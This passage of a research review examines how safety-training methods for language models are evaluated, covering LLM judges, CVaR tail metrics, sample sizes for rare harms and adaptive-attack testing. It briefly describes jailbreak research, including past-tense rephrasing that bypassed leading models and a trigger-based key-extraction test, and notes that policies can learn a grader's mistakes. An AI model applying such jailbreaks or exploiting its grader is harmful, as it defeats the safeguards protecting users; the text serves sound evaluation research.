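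*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) applies the validity objection to preference-training papers. It observes that many of them claim to reduce harm or improve reasoning but report little except win rates from LLM judges. A judge that gives one overall preference must weigh safety against style and completeness. If its instructions don't set the weights, it applies its own, which the paper calls implicit bias. The theorem that favours win rate doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't show that the preferences concern safety.

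The proposed remedies mostly involve tying claims to evidence. Bean and colleagues ask benchmark designers to define the property, measure its parts separately, sample prompts representatively, analyse failures and explain why the tasks support the claim. Stewart and colleagues hold that researchers must justify interpreting a score as a measure of a single property before using it to compare models. Checking a new benchmark against an older one is not enough because, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out, few if any older benchmarks have established construct validity.

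A paper can avoid much of this objection by claiming less. It needs a theory of safety to claim that its method makes models safer, but not to claim that the method beats DPO on a particular set of prompts, according to a particular judge.

### Robustness and the worst attempt

The security objection predates chatbots. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* mainly about image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing a few pixels. They call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence is effective only if no attack can bypass it. Random testing is poor evidence that no such attack exists. If a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

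An ordinary test estimates an average loss, $\mathbb{E}_x[L(f(x))]$, where $f$ is the model and $L$ is high when the model fails. Adversarial robustness concerns a different quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of inputs an attacker could substitute for $x$. A few hundred samples give a fair estimate of the average, but finding the maximum requires a search. If the search finds nothing, either the model is robust or the search was weak.

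Carlini and colleagues say every defence paper should specify a threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness often cannot be proved wrong. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works, and consider tests against non-adaptive attacks of "very limited utility". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it. It also suggests reporting the best attack for each input. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the prompts, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every prompt.

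Language models make this harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that nobody has a sensible definition of $A(x)$ for jailbreaks. Researchers could limit attacks on images to small pixel changes, but a jailbreaker can write anything. Automated searches over text are also weak, and when the paper was written, people still found better attacks than programs did. Rando and colleagues accept that models may have improved on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case.

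This objection applies only to papers that claim robustness against attackers or in the worst case. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. A jailbreak therefore does not refute a method claimed only to tolerate wrong labels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) attacks thirteen published defences and argues that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test. It does not conclude that the defences' techniques are worthless.

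### Better judges, or tasks that need none

The critics disagree about what should replace the standard tests. Beyer and colleagues would keep LLM judges and verify them better. *LLJ Cards* (2026) supports this approach with guiding questions for anyone who uses one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers must assess validity and reliability in the context of each use. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes keeping only the harmful behaviours that judges grade more consistently.

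Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) would often avoid using a judge model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* argues that current tests confuse what a model should refuse with how easily an attacker can change its behaviour. If a developer never trained a model to withhold copyrighted text, reproducing some reflects a design choice, not a failure of robustness. The paper proposes narrow tasks with clear outcomes, such as testing whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, or training a model to hide a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger and then testing whether an attack can extract the key. It also calls for open models, shared leaderboards and attacks that others can rerun. Feuer and colleagues similarly prefer questions with known answers, and Rando and colleagues want formal sub-problems when the aim is scientific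 understanding.

The Beyer and Schwinn papers share four authors, and Schwinn and colleagues call their approach complementary. But the remedies are in tension, because narrow tasks and easily judged behaviours make scores more reliable while covering less of what people mean by safety. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this "reality gap" and note that people rather than automated attacks discovered that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could jailbreak most leading models.

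A task without a judge could still be very useful for studying risk-aware training. A researcher could forbid a particular string, train with a CVaR objective, and use a simple program to check a million answers for the string. That would show whether the objective controls rare failures at all, though not whether it controls rare harms.

The critics also concede some points to the defenders. Schwinn and colleagues encourage work on models of about 7 billion parameters, because making even those robust is an unsolved problem. Beyer and colleagues include a section of opposing views, which says that small datasets speed up research and are sufficient when an effect is large, and that image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. That comparison is weak for rare harms, because people can see that generated images have improved but wouldn't notice dangerous answers falling from one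 in 10,000 to one in 100,000 without a good measurement.

Most of the remaining disagreements are empirical, and a particular kind of result would decide each of them:

| Point of dispute | For the standard tests | Against them | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and tails | A better average shows that a method works | Rare disasters barely affect an average | Enough answers to measure the tail directly, and a check of whether it ranks methods as the mean does |
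| Sample size | A few hundred prompts can rank methods | The error bars are often wider than the gaps | The same ranking on new prompts and new training runs |
| Grader reused from training | Every method faces the same grader | A method may learn the grader's mistakes | The gain remains when people or an unrelated grader score the answers |
| Judge bias | Shared errors cancel | Error rates differ between methods | Human labels for each method's answers, with both error rates reported separately |
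| Recognising harm | Judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other | That evidence comes from ordinary prompts | Human labels on the answers under test, including those the judge passed |
| Dataset coverage | Shared datasets make results comparable | They omit important harms | Scores that predict harm in real use and in categories left out of training |
| Model size | Small models allow controlled, repeatable tests | Larger models may behave differently | The same comparison at several sizes, with a stable ranking |
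| Adaptive attackers | Fixed attacks reveal relative progress | Attackers adjust to the defence | Strong attacks designed against each method, with equal budgets and a stated threat model |

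## What tail-risk methods optimise and what their papers report

Several groups have built training methods that aim to make rare bad outcomes rarer, mostly by using CVaR or a similar measure. An average win rate is weak evidence that such a method works. Some of the papers report on the worst outcomes, but others report only averages, or train against one tail and report on another. The word "risk" in a title does not indicate which of these a paper does.

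### Tails over prompts, answers and opponents

Suppose two models each answer 100 prompts 100 times, and each gives 100 harmful answers among its 10,000. Model A gives all of its harmful answers to a single prompt, while model B gives one to every prompt. Both models are harmful 1% of the time, and if each model's answers are pooled, the worst 1% are all harmful for both.

If the researcher ranks prompts instead, the worst 1% is a single prompt, to which A gives a harmful answer every time and B gives one 1% of the time. The order reverses if the researcher takes the worst 1% of answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. Of those answers, 1% are harmful for A and 100% for B. Measuring the worst prompts can therefore reveal a topic that training neglected, while measuring the worst answers to each prompt reveals occasional harmful answers to ordinary questions.

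Win rates add another tail, the rival answers that a model is least likely to beat. A model may beat most rivals easily but lose to a few nearly every time. A loss doesn't necessarily mean the answer was harmful, because a harmless answer can lose to a better harmless one.

Four methods cover most of this range. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduced risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF). Zhang and colleagues proposed Ra-DPO, a risk-aware variant of DPO. Chittepu and colleagues compared risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD) with Safe RLHF. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a game between models.

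| Method | Tail in training | Main results | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF | Lowest-scoring answers in each batch of prompts | Average score on low-scoring prompts | GPT-2, GPT-J |
| Ra-DPO | Next words that the policy has made much less likely than the reference model does | Average drift, preference accuracy, average win rate | GPT-2 Large, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B |
| RAD | Costliest answers, pooled over prompts | Share of safe answers, average and weighted cost, average win rate | Qwen2.5-3B |
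| Preference games | Opposing answers against which an answer does worst | Average win rate, and its CVaR over prompts | A fine-tuned Llama model |

Horwitz and colleagues say the method closest to their own work is a 2026 one by Sabbaghi and others, whose risk measure ranges over policies near the trained one. Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned training takes the worst answers to each prompt separately, which none of the four methods does.

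### Training on the worst of each batch

RA-RLHF changes ordinary RLHF at one point. In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of prompts and a reward model scores the answers. Ordinary RLHF learns from the whole batch. RA-RLHF keeps only a set $B_0$ of the lowest-scoring answers and updates the policy on those, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in B_0}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

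A policy trained only on failures would have few successes to learn from, so Chaudhary and colleagues begin with full batches and shrink them gradually. In the settings they compare, the share of each batch they keep falls to between 20% and 40%, and reaches that level only when training is 95% complete. Training on a tail this broad can teach a model to cope with hard cases, but a failure that happens once in 10,000 answers will rarely appear in a batch. The tail also mixes low scores caused by hard prompts with low scores caused by the model happening to write something bad.

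The tests used three text-completion tasks. In one, the model read the opening of a film review and had to finish it positively. In the other two, it had to avoid toxic language while continuing Wikipedia discussion comments or passages from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Most of the results are for the 117-million-parameter GPT-2.

The results cover a different group of cases from the one used in training. For film reviews, Chaudhary and colleagues scored the openings, selected those at −2.5 or below, and averaged the scores of the model's continuations. A continuation that turned negative after a mild opening would not enter this average, and within the selected group, positive continuations could offset a very negative one. The figure is therefore useful as an average over hard prompts, but it is not the CVaR of what the model wrote.

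On that measure, RA-RLHF scored −0.44 and ordinary RLHF −1.16. Each figure is a mean of three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.37, so the gap is suggestive but could be due to chance. The toxicity results are firmer, with no standard deviation above 0.08. On a scale where higher means less toxic, RA-RLHF raised the score from 1.69 to 2.06 on the Wikipedia comments and from 2.56 to 2.83 on RealToxicityPrompts. But the cut-off for a "tail" prompt in these two tasks was +5. Two toxic prompts printed in the paper score −3.60 and −2.57, so the tail must also include much less toxic prompts.

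Chaudhary and colleagues also tried the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on film reviews. It scored −1.11 with RA-RLHF and −1.51 with ordinary RLHF. This was a single run that ended after 70% of the training data because of a time limit.

The classifiers that graded these tests very probably supplied the training reward as well. Chaudhary and colleagues trained against an existing reward model for each task and took their test scores from a public sentiment classifier and a public toxicity classifier. They use the phrase "environment reward" for both the training reward and the scores on test prompts. If the same classifiers provided the reward, the results show that the policy learned to score well on them when given harsh prompts, but not whether another grader would score its outputs similarly.

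In one of the printed examples, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at the words "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued that the acting was fantastic and that the writer would watch the film over and over again. The prompt scored −2.99 and the continuation scored +0.69. This counts as a success because the aim was positive text, but a model could do well on this task and still give dangerous advice.

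### Drift from the reference model

Ra-DPO applies its risk measure to something other than harm. Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, both the policy and the reference model assign a probability to everything that could come next. Ra-DPO looks at how far these probabilities have moved apart:

$$D(x,y) = \sum_{t} \mathrm{CVaR}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z \mid x, y^{<t})}\right)$$

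Here $y^{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$, and $z$ is any token that could come next. If an ordinary average replaced CVaR, the sum would be the sequential KL divergence, which adds up the KL divergence at each token. CVaR concentrates on the tokens that the policy has made much less likely.

For example, suppose the reference model gives a polite word a probability of 90% and a slur 10%, and training changes these to 95% and 5%. The two log ratios are −0.05 and 0.69. Their average, weighted by the reference probabilities, is only 0.02, but CVaR over the worst tenth is 0.69. Ra-DPO would measure a large drift, although the policy has become less likely to use the slur. It would measure the same drift if the probabilities were swapped and the polite word became less likely.

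Applying CVaR at every token is also stricter than applying it once to the finished answer. If an answer has two tokens, and each independently gets a penalty of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the four equally likely totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The worst half of these totals average 1.5. Taking the worst half at each token instead gives 1 both times, for a total of 2. Zhang and colleagues chose the token-by-token form, which they call nested, partly because it fits how a language model generates text.

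Their loss adds the drift to the usual DPO loss. If $u$ is the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, and $c$ is a weight, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(u - c\beta\,[D(x,y_l) - D(x,y_w)]\big)\Big]$$

In the first version, where $c = 1$, training lowers the loss both by reducing drift along the rejected answer and by increasing drift along the preferred one. The second version treats drift along the preferred answer, $D(x,y_w)$, as a constant during each update, which removes the incentive to increase it.

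Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews and two Pythia models on HH-RLHF. They report that Ra-DPO almost always matches or beats earlier methods on preference accuracy while drifting less, as measured by average sequential KL. This supports their main claim about balancing performance against drift. It does not show what happens in the tail, even the tail of drift, because sequential KL is the average that the method was meant to improve on.

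Among the HH-RLHF models, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons after correction for length, and DPO won 44.7%. TDPO₂ is a more informative comparison because its loss is nearly the same as Ra-DPO's, but with ordinary KL in place of CVaR. It won 52.2%, so using CVaR seems to raise the average win rate by about 3.5 points.

The paper is inconsistent about which model these models were compared with. The description of the experiment names and links to a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from the OpenAssistant project, but the table's caption and the discussion of the results name a version of GPT-4. The second version of the paper doesn't correct this. The opponent is much more likely to have been the Pythia model. Qu and colleagues' DPO variant, trained from the far stronger Llama-3-8B, won only 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and it is hard to believe that a Pythia model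 with at most 2.8 billion parameters beat GPT-4 more than half the time. The ranking of the training methods holds either way, because all of them faced the same opponent, but a reader who relied on the caption would badly overestimate the models.

None of these measurements counts harmful answers. A model could stay close to its reference model and keep all of that model's dangerous habits.

### What RAD's constraint allows

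RAD concerns harm, as measured by a cost model. Safe RLHF limits the average cost, while RAD compares the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Each model's costs, pooled over prompts, can be sorted from lowest to highest. If the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position, the reference distribution has *first-order stochastic dominance* over the trained model's. The trained model is then no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost threshold, and its mean cost and its CVaR at any level are no higher.

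Two distributions often fail this test in both directions, so Chittepu and colleagues replaced it with a number. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at position $q$ in the ranking, where $q$ runs from 0 to 1. RAD maximises reward under the constraint

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\; 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The integral adds up the gaps where the trained model has the lower cost and ignores those where it has the higher cost. The constant $\kappa$ is the required improvement, which the paper sets to 10.

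Because the constraint ignores negative gaps, a policy can satisfy it even when its worst costs rise. Suppose the reference model's costs are 4, 4, 4 and 4, and training changes them to 0, 0, 0 and 6. The positive gaps are 4, 4 and 4, which average 3 over the four positions, so the policy satisfies the constraint for any $\kappa$ up to 3. The mean cost falls from 4 to 1.5, but the cost in the worst quarter rises from 4 to 6. If the last cost were 20 instead of 6, the positive gaps would still average 3, although the mean cost would have risen to 5.

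Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the measure "does not by itself certify" dominance. Their theorem on risk measures guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ only "provided reverse violations vanish". A reverse violation is a position in the ranking where the trained model has the higher cost. In the example with a 6, the reverse violation is 2 at one position out of four, or 0.5 on average. Subtracting that average from 3 gives 2.5, the amount by which the mean fell. Chittepu and colleagues add that in practice reverse violations shrink during training and typically approach zero.

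RAD also has weighted versions that count some positions in the ranking more than others. The CVaR weighting counts only the worst part. If that part is the worst quarter, the example above fails the constraint, because the trained model never has a lower cost there. The same problem can still occur within the worst quarter. If it contains four costs of 4, and training changes them to 0, 0, 0 and 20, their average rises to 5 while the weighted constraint again records an improvement of 3.

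The evidence suggests that this mostly didn't happen in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues report the positive gaps minus the reverse violations, which equals the true difference in average or weighted cost. Every version of RAD improved on the reference model in both, which rules out the worst trades on the test prompts, at least according to the cost model. It doesn't establish dominance, because a large improvement at some positions could outweigh a small violation at the very end of the ranking.

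### RAD against Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF is the harder comparison. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so Chittepu and colleagues made the comparison fair by setting Safe RLHF's limit on average cost at −10, to match the improvement required in RAD. They then trained seven versions of RAD, three times each. The CVaR version counts the worst tenth of costs, and the VaR version counts costs around a single position in the ranking of costs. The last four versions in the table count every position but give more weight to higher costs.

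| RAD version | Answers rated safe | Gain in average cost | Gain in weighted cost | HarmBench wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | +7.9 ± 11.2 | +7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| VaR | 88% | −66.1 ± 46.7 | −3.0 ± 10.9 | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | +56.6 ± 10.4 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | −7.3 ± 7.6 | −0.5 ± 11.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | +5.7 ± 5.0 | +27.9 ± 15.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
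| Power | 96% | −3.5 ± 6.3 | +9.5 ± 8.7 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 ± 11.0 | +22.2 ± 10.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |

A positive gain means RAD had a lower cost than Safe RLHF, and the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs. The gains in the fourth column use each version's own weighting, so their sizes can't be compared between rows.

Chittepu and colleagues conclude that RAD produces more safe answers than Safe RLHF, which had 93% of its answers rated safe. This holds for five of RAD's seven versions, but not for the uniform and VaR ones. The CVaR version's gain in weighted cost is more than five times its standard deviation, while no other version's gain is much more than twice its standard deviation. The paper's clearest tail result is therefore that training on the worst tenth of costs improved the worst tenth, as scored by the cost model used in training.

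Some versions traded helpfulness for safety. According to the reward model, the VaR, CVaR and linear versions gave less helpful answers than Safe RLHF, while the other four were about as helpful.

On HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all seven versions beat the reference model, with win rates of 67% to 77%. Against Safe RLHF, the power version has the most convincing lead, because its win and loss rates varied by less than three percentage points between runs. The new prompts and separate judge make these results better evidence of general safety than the BeaverTails scores. But an average win rate doesn't show whether the rare, most harmful answers became less common, and when both answers are harmful, the less harmful one still counts as a win.

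### When a harmful answer counts as a win

Horwitz and colleagues are the only group of the four to report the CVaR of a win rate. Their method starts from a view of preference training as a game, in which a policy tries to write answers that beat an opponent's. In practice the opponent is the policy itself. Ordinary versions of this game give each answer $y$ a value equal to its average chance of winning. The risk-sensitive version replaces the average with a risk measure $\mathcal{R}$ over the opposing answers $y''$:

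$$s(y) = \mathcal{R}_{\,y'' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y'' \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the opponent's distribution over answers. Training then makes the policy favour one answer over another in proportion to the difference in their values.

Suppose a cautious answer beats each of four opposing answers 60% of the time, while a bolder one beats three of them 80% of the time and the fourth only 10%. The bolder answer does better in the ordinary game because its average win rate is 62.5%. If $\mathcal{R}$ is CVaR over the worst quarter of opposing answers, only each answer's worst matchup counts, so the cautious answer scores 60% and the bolder one 10%. Horwitz and colleagues also try entropic risk, which includes every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight.

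Their general formula allows for risk over prompts, sampled answers, groups such as annotators, and opponents. They concentrate on opponents because risk over opponents changes the game itself. Risk over prompts affects the path of training but not the ideal policy for each prompt, because a perfectly flexible model could fit every prompt at once, however much extra weight the hard ones were given.

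The test, however, uses a tail over prompts. Horwitz and colleagues trained their models on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared them with eight opponents. Five were copies of the starting model sampled with different amounts of randomness, from very conservative to nearly incoherent, and three were other small models. For each prompt they computed the win rate over all eight opponents, then averaged the lowest 12.5% of these win rates.

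This can miss the tail that the method trains on. Suppose a model beats seven of the eight opponents on every prompt but always loses to the eighth. Its win rate is 87.5% on every prompt, so its CVaR over prompts is also 87.5%, despite the constant losses to one opponent. Horwitz and colleagues recognise that the two kinds of risk are distinct and treat improvement on several groups of prompts as a sign that the benefits are broad. That is a fair empirical claim, but the improvement doesn't directly test the objective.

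The definition of a win matters more for safety. The policy wins if an LLM judge prefers its answer and the PKU cost model rates that answer as safer than the opponent's, so a harmful answer can win. Suppose a prompt asks how to make a poison. The opponent gives a complete recipe with a cost of 12, and the policy gives a clearer but partial one with a cost of 5. Any cost above zero means the answer is harmful, but the policy still wins if the judge prefers its answer. It could beat all eight opponents this way and score 100% on the prompt.

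Conversely, a harmless answer from the policy doesn't count as a win if both models decline politely and the opponent's refusal has a slightly lower cost. The prompts with the lowest win rates may therefore not be the ones with the most dangerous answers.

The results fit this reading. The table shows the average win rate (%) on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each of four groups. "Conflict" prompts are those where annotators preferred the less safe answer.

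| Training | Random prompts | Conflict | Most severe harm | Low-severity harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| Entropic risk, strength 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| Entropic risk, strength 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
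| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Every model did best on the prompts associated with the most severe harm, which would be a strange result for a measure of harm. Horwitz and colleagues suggest that explicit safety violations provide a clearer training signal. Alternatively, the opponents may have given worse answers to these prompts, which made it easier to be the safer of the two.

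The strongest version, entropic risk at strength 10, improved on the ordinary game in all four groups. Its 10-point gain on random prompts is about as large as the uncertainty the paper gives for each figure. Each group has 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is 12 or 13 prompts, too few for a precise estimate.

The other versions are less consistent. Both CVaR versions beat the ordinary game on random and conflict prompts but scored slightly below it on the two groups defined by severity. Training on the worst 12.5% of opposing answers gave lower scores than training on the worst 25% in three of the four groups, even though the test measures a worst 12.5%. In Horwitz and colleagues' comparison of five risk-trained versions across four groups at the 25% level, seven of the twenty results are worse than the ordinary game, although they write that risk-trained objectives "consistently improve the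 tail".

### Better averages and better tails together

Defenders of these papers can reply that developers want models that are better in ordinary use and also fail less often. On this view, a method that improves both deserves credit even if its paper leads with average results.

Horwitz and colleagues argue this most directly, calling it "robustness without a performance tax". On random prompts, their two main risk-trained versions matched or beat the ordinary game against every opponent, and safety win rates rose by one to three points with no loss in preference win rate. Together with the CVaR results for entropic risk, this supports a joint improvement, though one measured in win rates rather than harm. Chaudhary and colleagues also report better scores across all prompts, with the largest differences on the harshest ones. Zhang and colleagues report a better average win rate with less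 average drift, but these averages provide no evidence about the tail. RAD's exponential and Wang versions had lower average and weighted costs than Safe RLHF, but the reductions in average cost are small compared with the variation between runs.

When the mean and the CVaR improve together, it is harder to credit the risk measure. If every score rises by one point, both rise by one point, and any better training method could produce that result. Horwitz and colleagues partly address this by dividing CVaR by the mean. Averaged over the four groups of prompts, this ratio was 65.6% for the ordinary game and 69.7% for entropic risk at strength 10. But a uniform improvement also raises the ratio. A model with a mean of 50 and a CVaR of 30 has a ratio of 60%, and adding ten points to every score raises it to 67%.

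Chittepu and colleagues' CVaR model provides the best evidence that a risk measure changed the tail specifically. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its cost in the worst tenth of cases was much lower. A general improvement would have lowered the average too, so the objective must have traded some safety in ordinary cases for more safety in bad ones, as measured by the cost model.

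When a method improves both average and worst-case scores, a researcher could separate the two effects by comparing models with the same average score. RA-RLHF would be a good method to test this way. Its model predicted positive reviews written by people slightly less well than ordinary RLHF did, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 47.4 against 44.3, so it may have gained reward simply by moving further from normal text. Ordinary RLHF with a weaker drift penalty might reach the same average score. If its worst continuations were still worse than RA-RLHF's, the risk-averse objective would explain the difference.

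## How many samples it takes to measure a rare harm

A test of a few hundred prompts may reveal few or none of the rare failures that risk-aware methods aim to prevent. If a model answers 100 prompts harmlessly, its true failure rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would produce no failures on 100 prompts 37% of the time.

### What a clean test rules out

If a model fails on each prompt with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. As $p$ rises, a clean test becomes less and less likely. The usual cut-off is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

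$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in $n$ trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 prompts without a failure, the bound is 3%, so the model could still fail 30,000 times in a million requests. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts without a failure.

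The rule assumes independent trials, so running the same 100 prompts 30 times each is not equivalent to running 3,000 different prompts. If 1% of prompts always make the model fail, a set of 100 will miss all of them 37% of the time, however many answers the researcher samples for each.

Comparing two models takes far more data than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose a new training method cuts the harm rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A researcher needs about 47,000 independent answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, even if the judge makes no errors.

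### The sampling error of CVaR

Every test has a worst 1% of scores, so a researcher can always compute a CVaR, even from a test that contains no disasters. With $n$ answers, the estimate averages only about $\alpha n$ scores, which is five when $n = 500$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, follows from another formula for CVaR, which Liu and colleagues use in training:

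$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - Z)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Here $(\eta - Z)_+$ is the amount by which a score falls short of a threshold $\eta$, or zero if it doesn't. The best threshold is the value at risk. Small changes in $\eta$ barely matter near the maximum, so in a large sample nearly all the error comes from averaging the shortfalls. A fraction $1-\alpha$ of these are zero. The rest have a mean of $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ and a variance $s^2$, which is the variance of the scores inside the tail. Working out the variance of that mixture gives

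$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}}$$

The denominator is the number of cases in the tail. The second term in the numerator accounts for the chance that the sample may contain too many or too few tail cases, which moves the threshold. If scores follow a bell curve, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about three times as many cases for the worst 12.5% and about 21 times as many for the worst 1%.

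This formula can be badly misleading when disasters are rare, because researchers have to estimate $s^2$ from the same sample. If one answer in 1,000 is disastrous, 61% of tests with 500 answers will contain no disaster. In those tests the CVaR will look good and its standard error will look small.

### A ten-point gain on a dozen prompts

In the risk-sensitive games paper, the ten-point gain on the worst 12.5% of random prompts (37.1 ± 9.5% against 27.1 ± 12.3%) is based on 12 or 13 prompts out of 100.

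Horwitz and colleagues do not say beside the table what its ± means. Their description of the experiments mentions standard deviations across runs, while an appendix mentions 95% bootstrap intervals for the mean and for CVaR over the worst 25%. A bootstrap draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, recomputes the result, and does this many times (here 2,000) to see how much the result varies. The ± more likely refers to the bootstrap, because the same table gives 4.8 ± 2.5 for a single model that the researchers downloaded ready-made. That model has no training runs to vary across, although repeated rounds of sampling from it could vary.

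If the ± is half the width of a 95% interval, the two standard errors are about 4.8 and 6.3 points. Treating the results as independent gives a gap of 10 ± 15.5 points, which includes zero. If the ± is instead a standard deviation over, say, three training runs, the gap is about 1.1 times its standard error.

The results are not independent, however, because every model answered the same prompts and faced the same eight opponents. A prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, so part of the error cancels in the difference:

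$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_1\,\mathrm{SE}_2$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors. With $\rho = 0.5$ the gap is 10 ± 11.2 points, and with $\rho = 0.8$ it is 10 ± 7.4. Under the bootstrap reading, the correlation must exceed about 0.6 for the interval to exclude zero. It may be that high, but sharing prompts narrows the interval less for CVaR than for a mean, because the two models may have different worst prompts. Horwitz and colleagues report differences in CVaR over the worst 25% without intervals. They could check whether the interval excludes zero without new data, by resampling the prompts for both models together and recomputing the gap each time.

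Their other results on random prompts give some evidence that the gain is real. All five risk-trained versions scored between 30.8% and 37.1%, while all three ordinary versions scored between 22.9% and 27.9%. But every model was tested on the same few hard prompts, so the five results are not independent. The 37.1% is also likely to be too high, because it is the best of five noisy results.

Noise in each prompt's measured win rate also biases CVaR. Suppose a model's answers win half the time on every prompt, so its true CVaR over prompts is 50%. If a researcher samples four answers per prompt and records each as a win or a loss, then by chance about one prompt in 16 will lose all four and another four in 16 will win only once. The worst 12.5% of measured win rates will then average 12.5%. Horwitz and colleagues also sampled four answers per prompt, though their comparison with eight opponents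 gives a finer measurement than a single win or loss per answer. They found that the answers of risk-trained models varied less in quality than those of ordinary models. More consistent answers shrink the bias, so part of the measured gain could come from steadier win rates rather than better performance on the hardest prompts.

### When the judge's mistakes fill the tail

The calculations so far assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are harmful, and that a safety judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Among 100,000 answers, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision is 90 out of 2,088, or about 4%. A researcher who treated the flagged answers as the model's rare harmful ones would mostly be studying harmless answers.

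The reported harm rate would be 2.09%. A second model with half the true harm rate would still get 2.04%. If the judge's false positive rate were 2.05% on the second model's answers instead of 2%, the second model would appear more harmful than the first.

The number of samples needed grows quickly as harms become rarer. The last two columns of the table give the number of answers needed from each model for an 80% chance of detecting that one model's harm rate is half the other's.

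| True harm rate of the worse model | Clean answers needed to bound the rate at this level | To detect a halving, perfect judge | To detect a halving, judge in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 4,700 | 21,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 470,000 | 160 million |

A cost model that gives graded scores may do better than a judge that only passes or flags answers, if it ranks harmful answers above its false alarms. A researcher can also have people read every answer the judge flags, which in the example is 2,088 answers instead of 100,000. This removes the false alarms but misses the 10 harmful answers among the 97,912 that the judge passed. Finding those by random checks would be slow, because only about one in 10,000 passed answers is harmful.

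Adding a second judge with the same error rates, and counting a flag only when both agree, would raise the precision to 67% if their errors were independent. Judges trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### Looking where harm is likely

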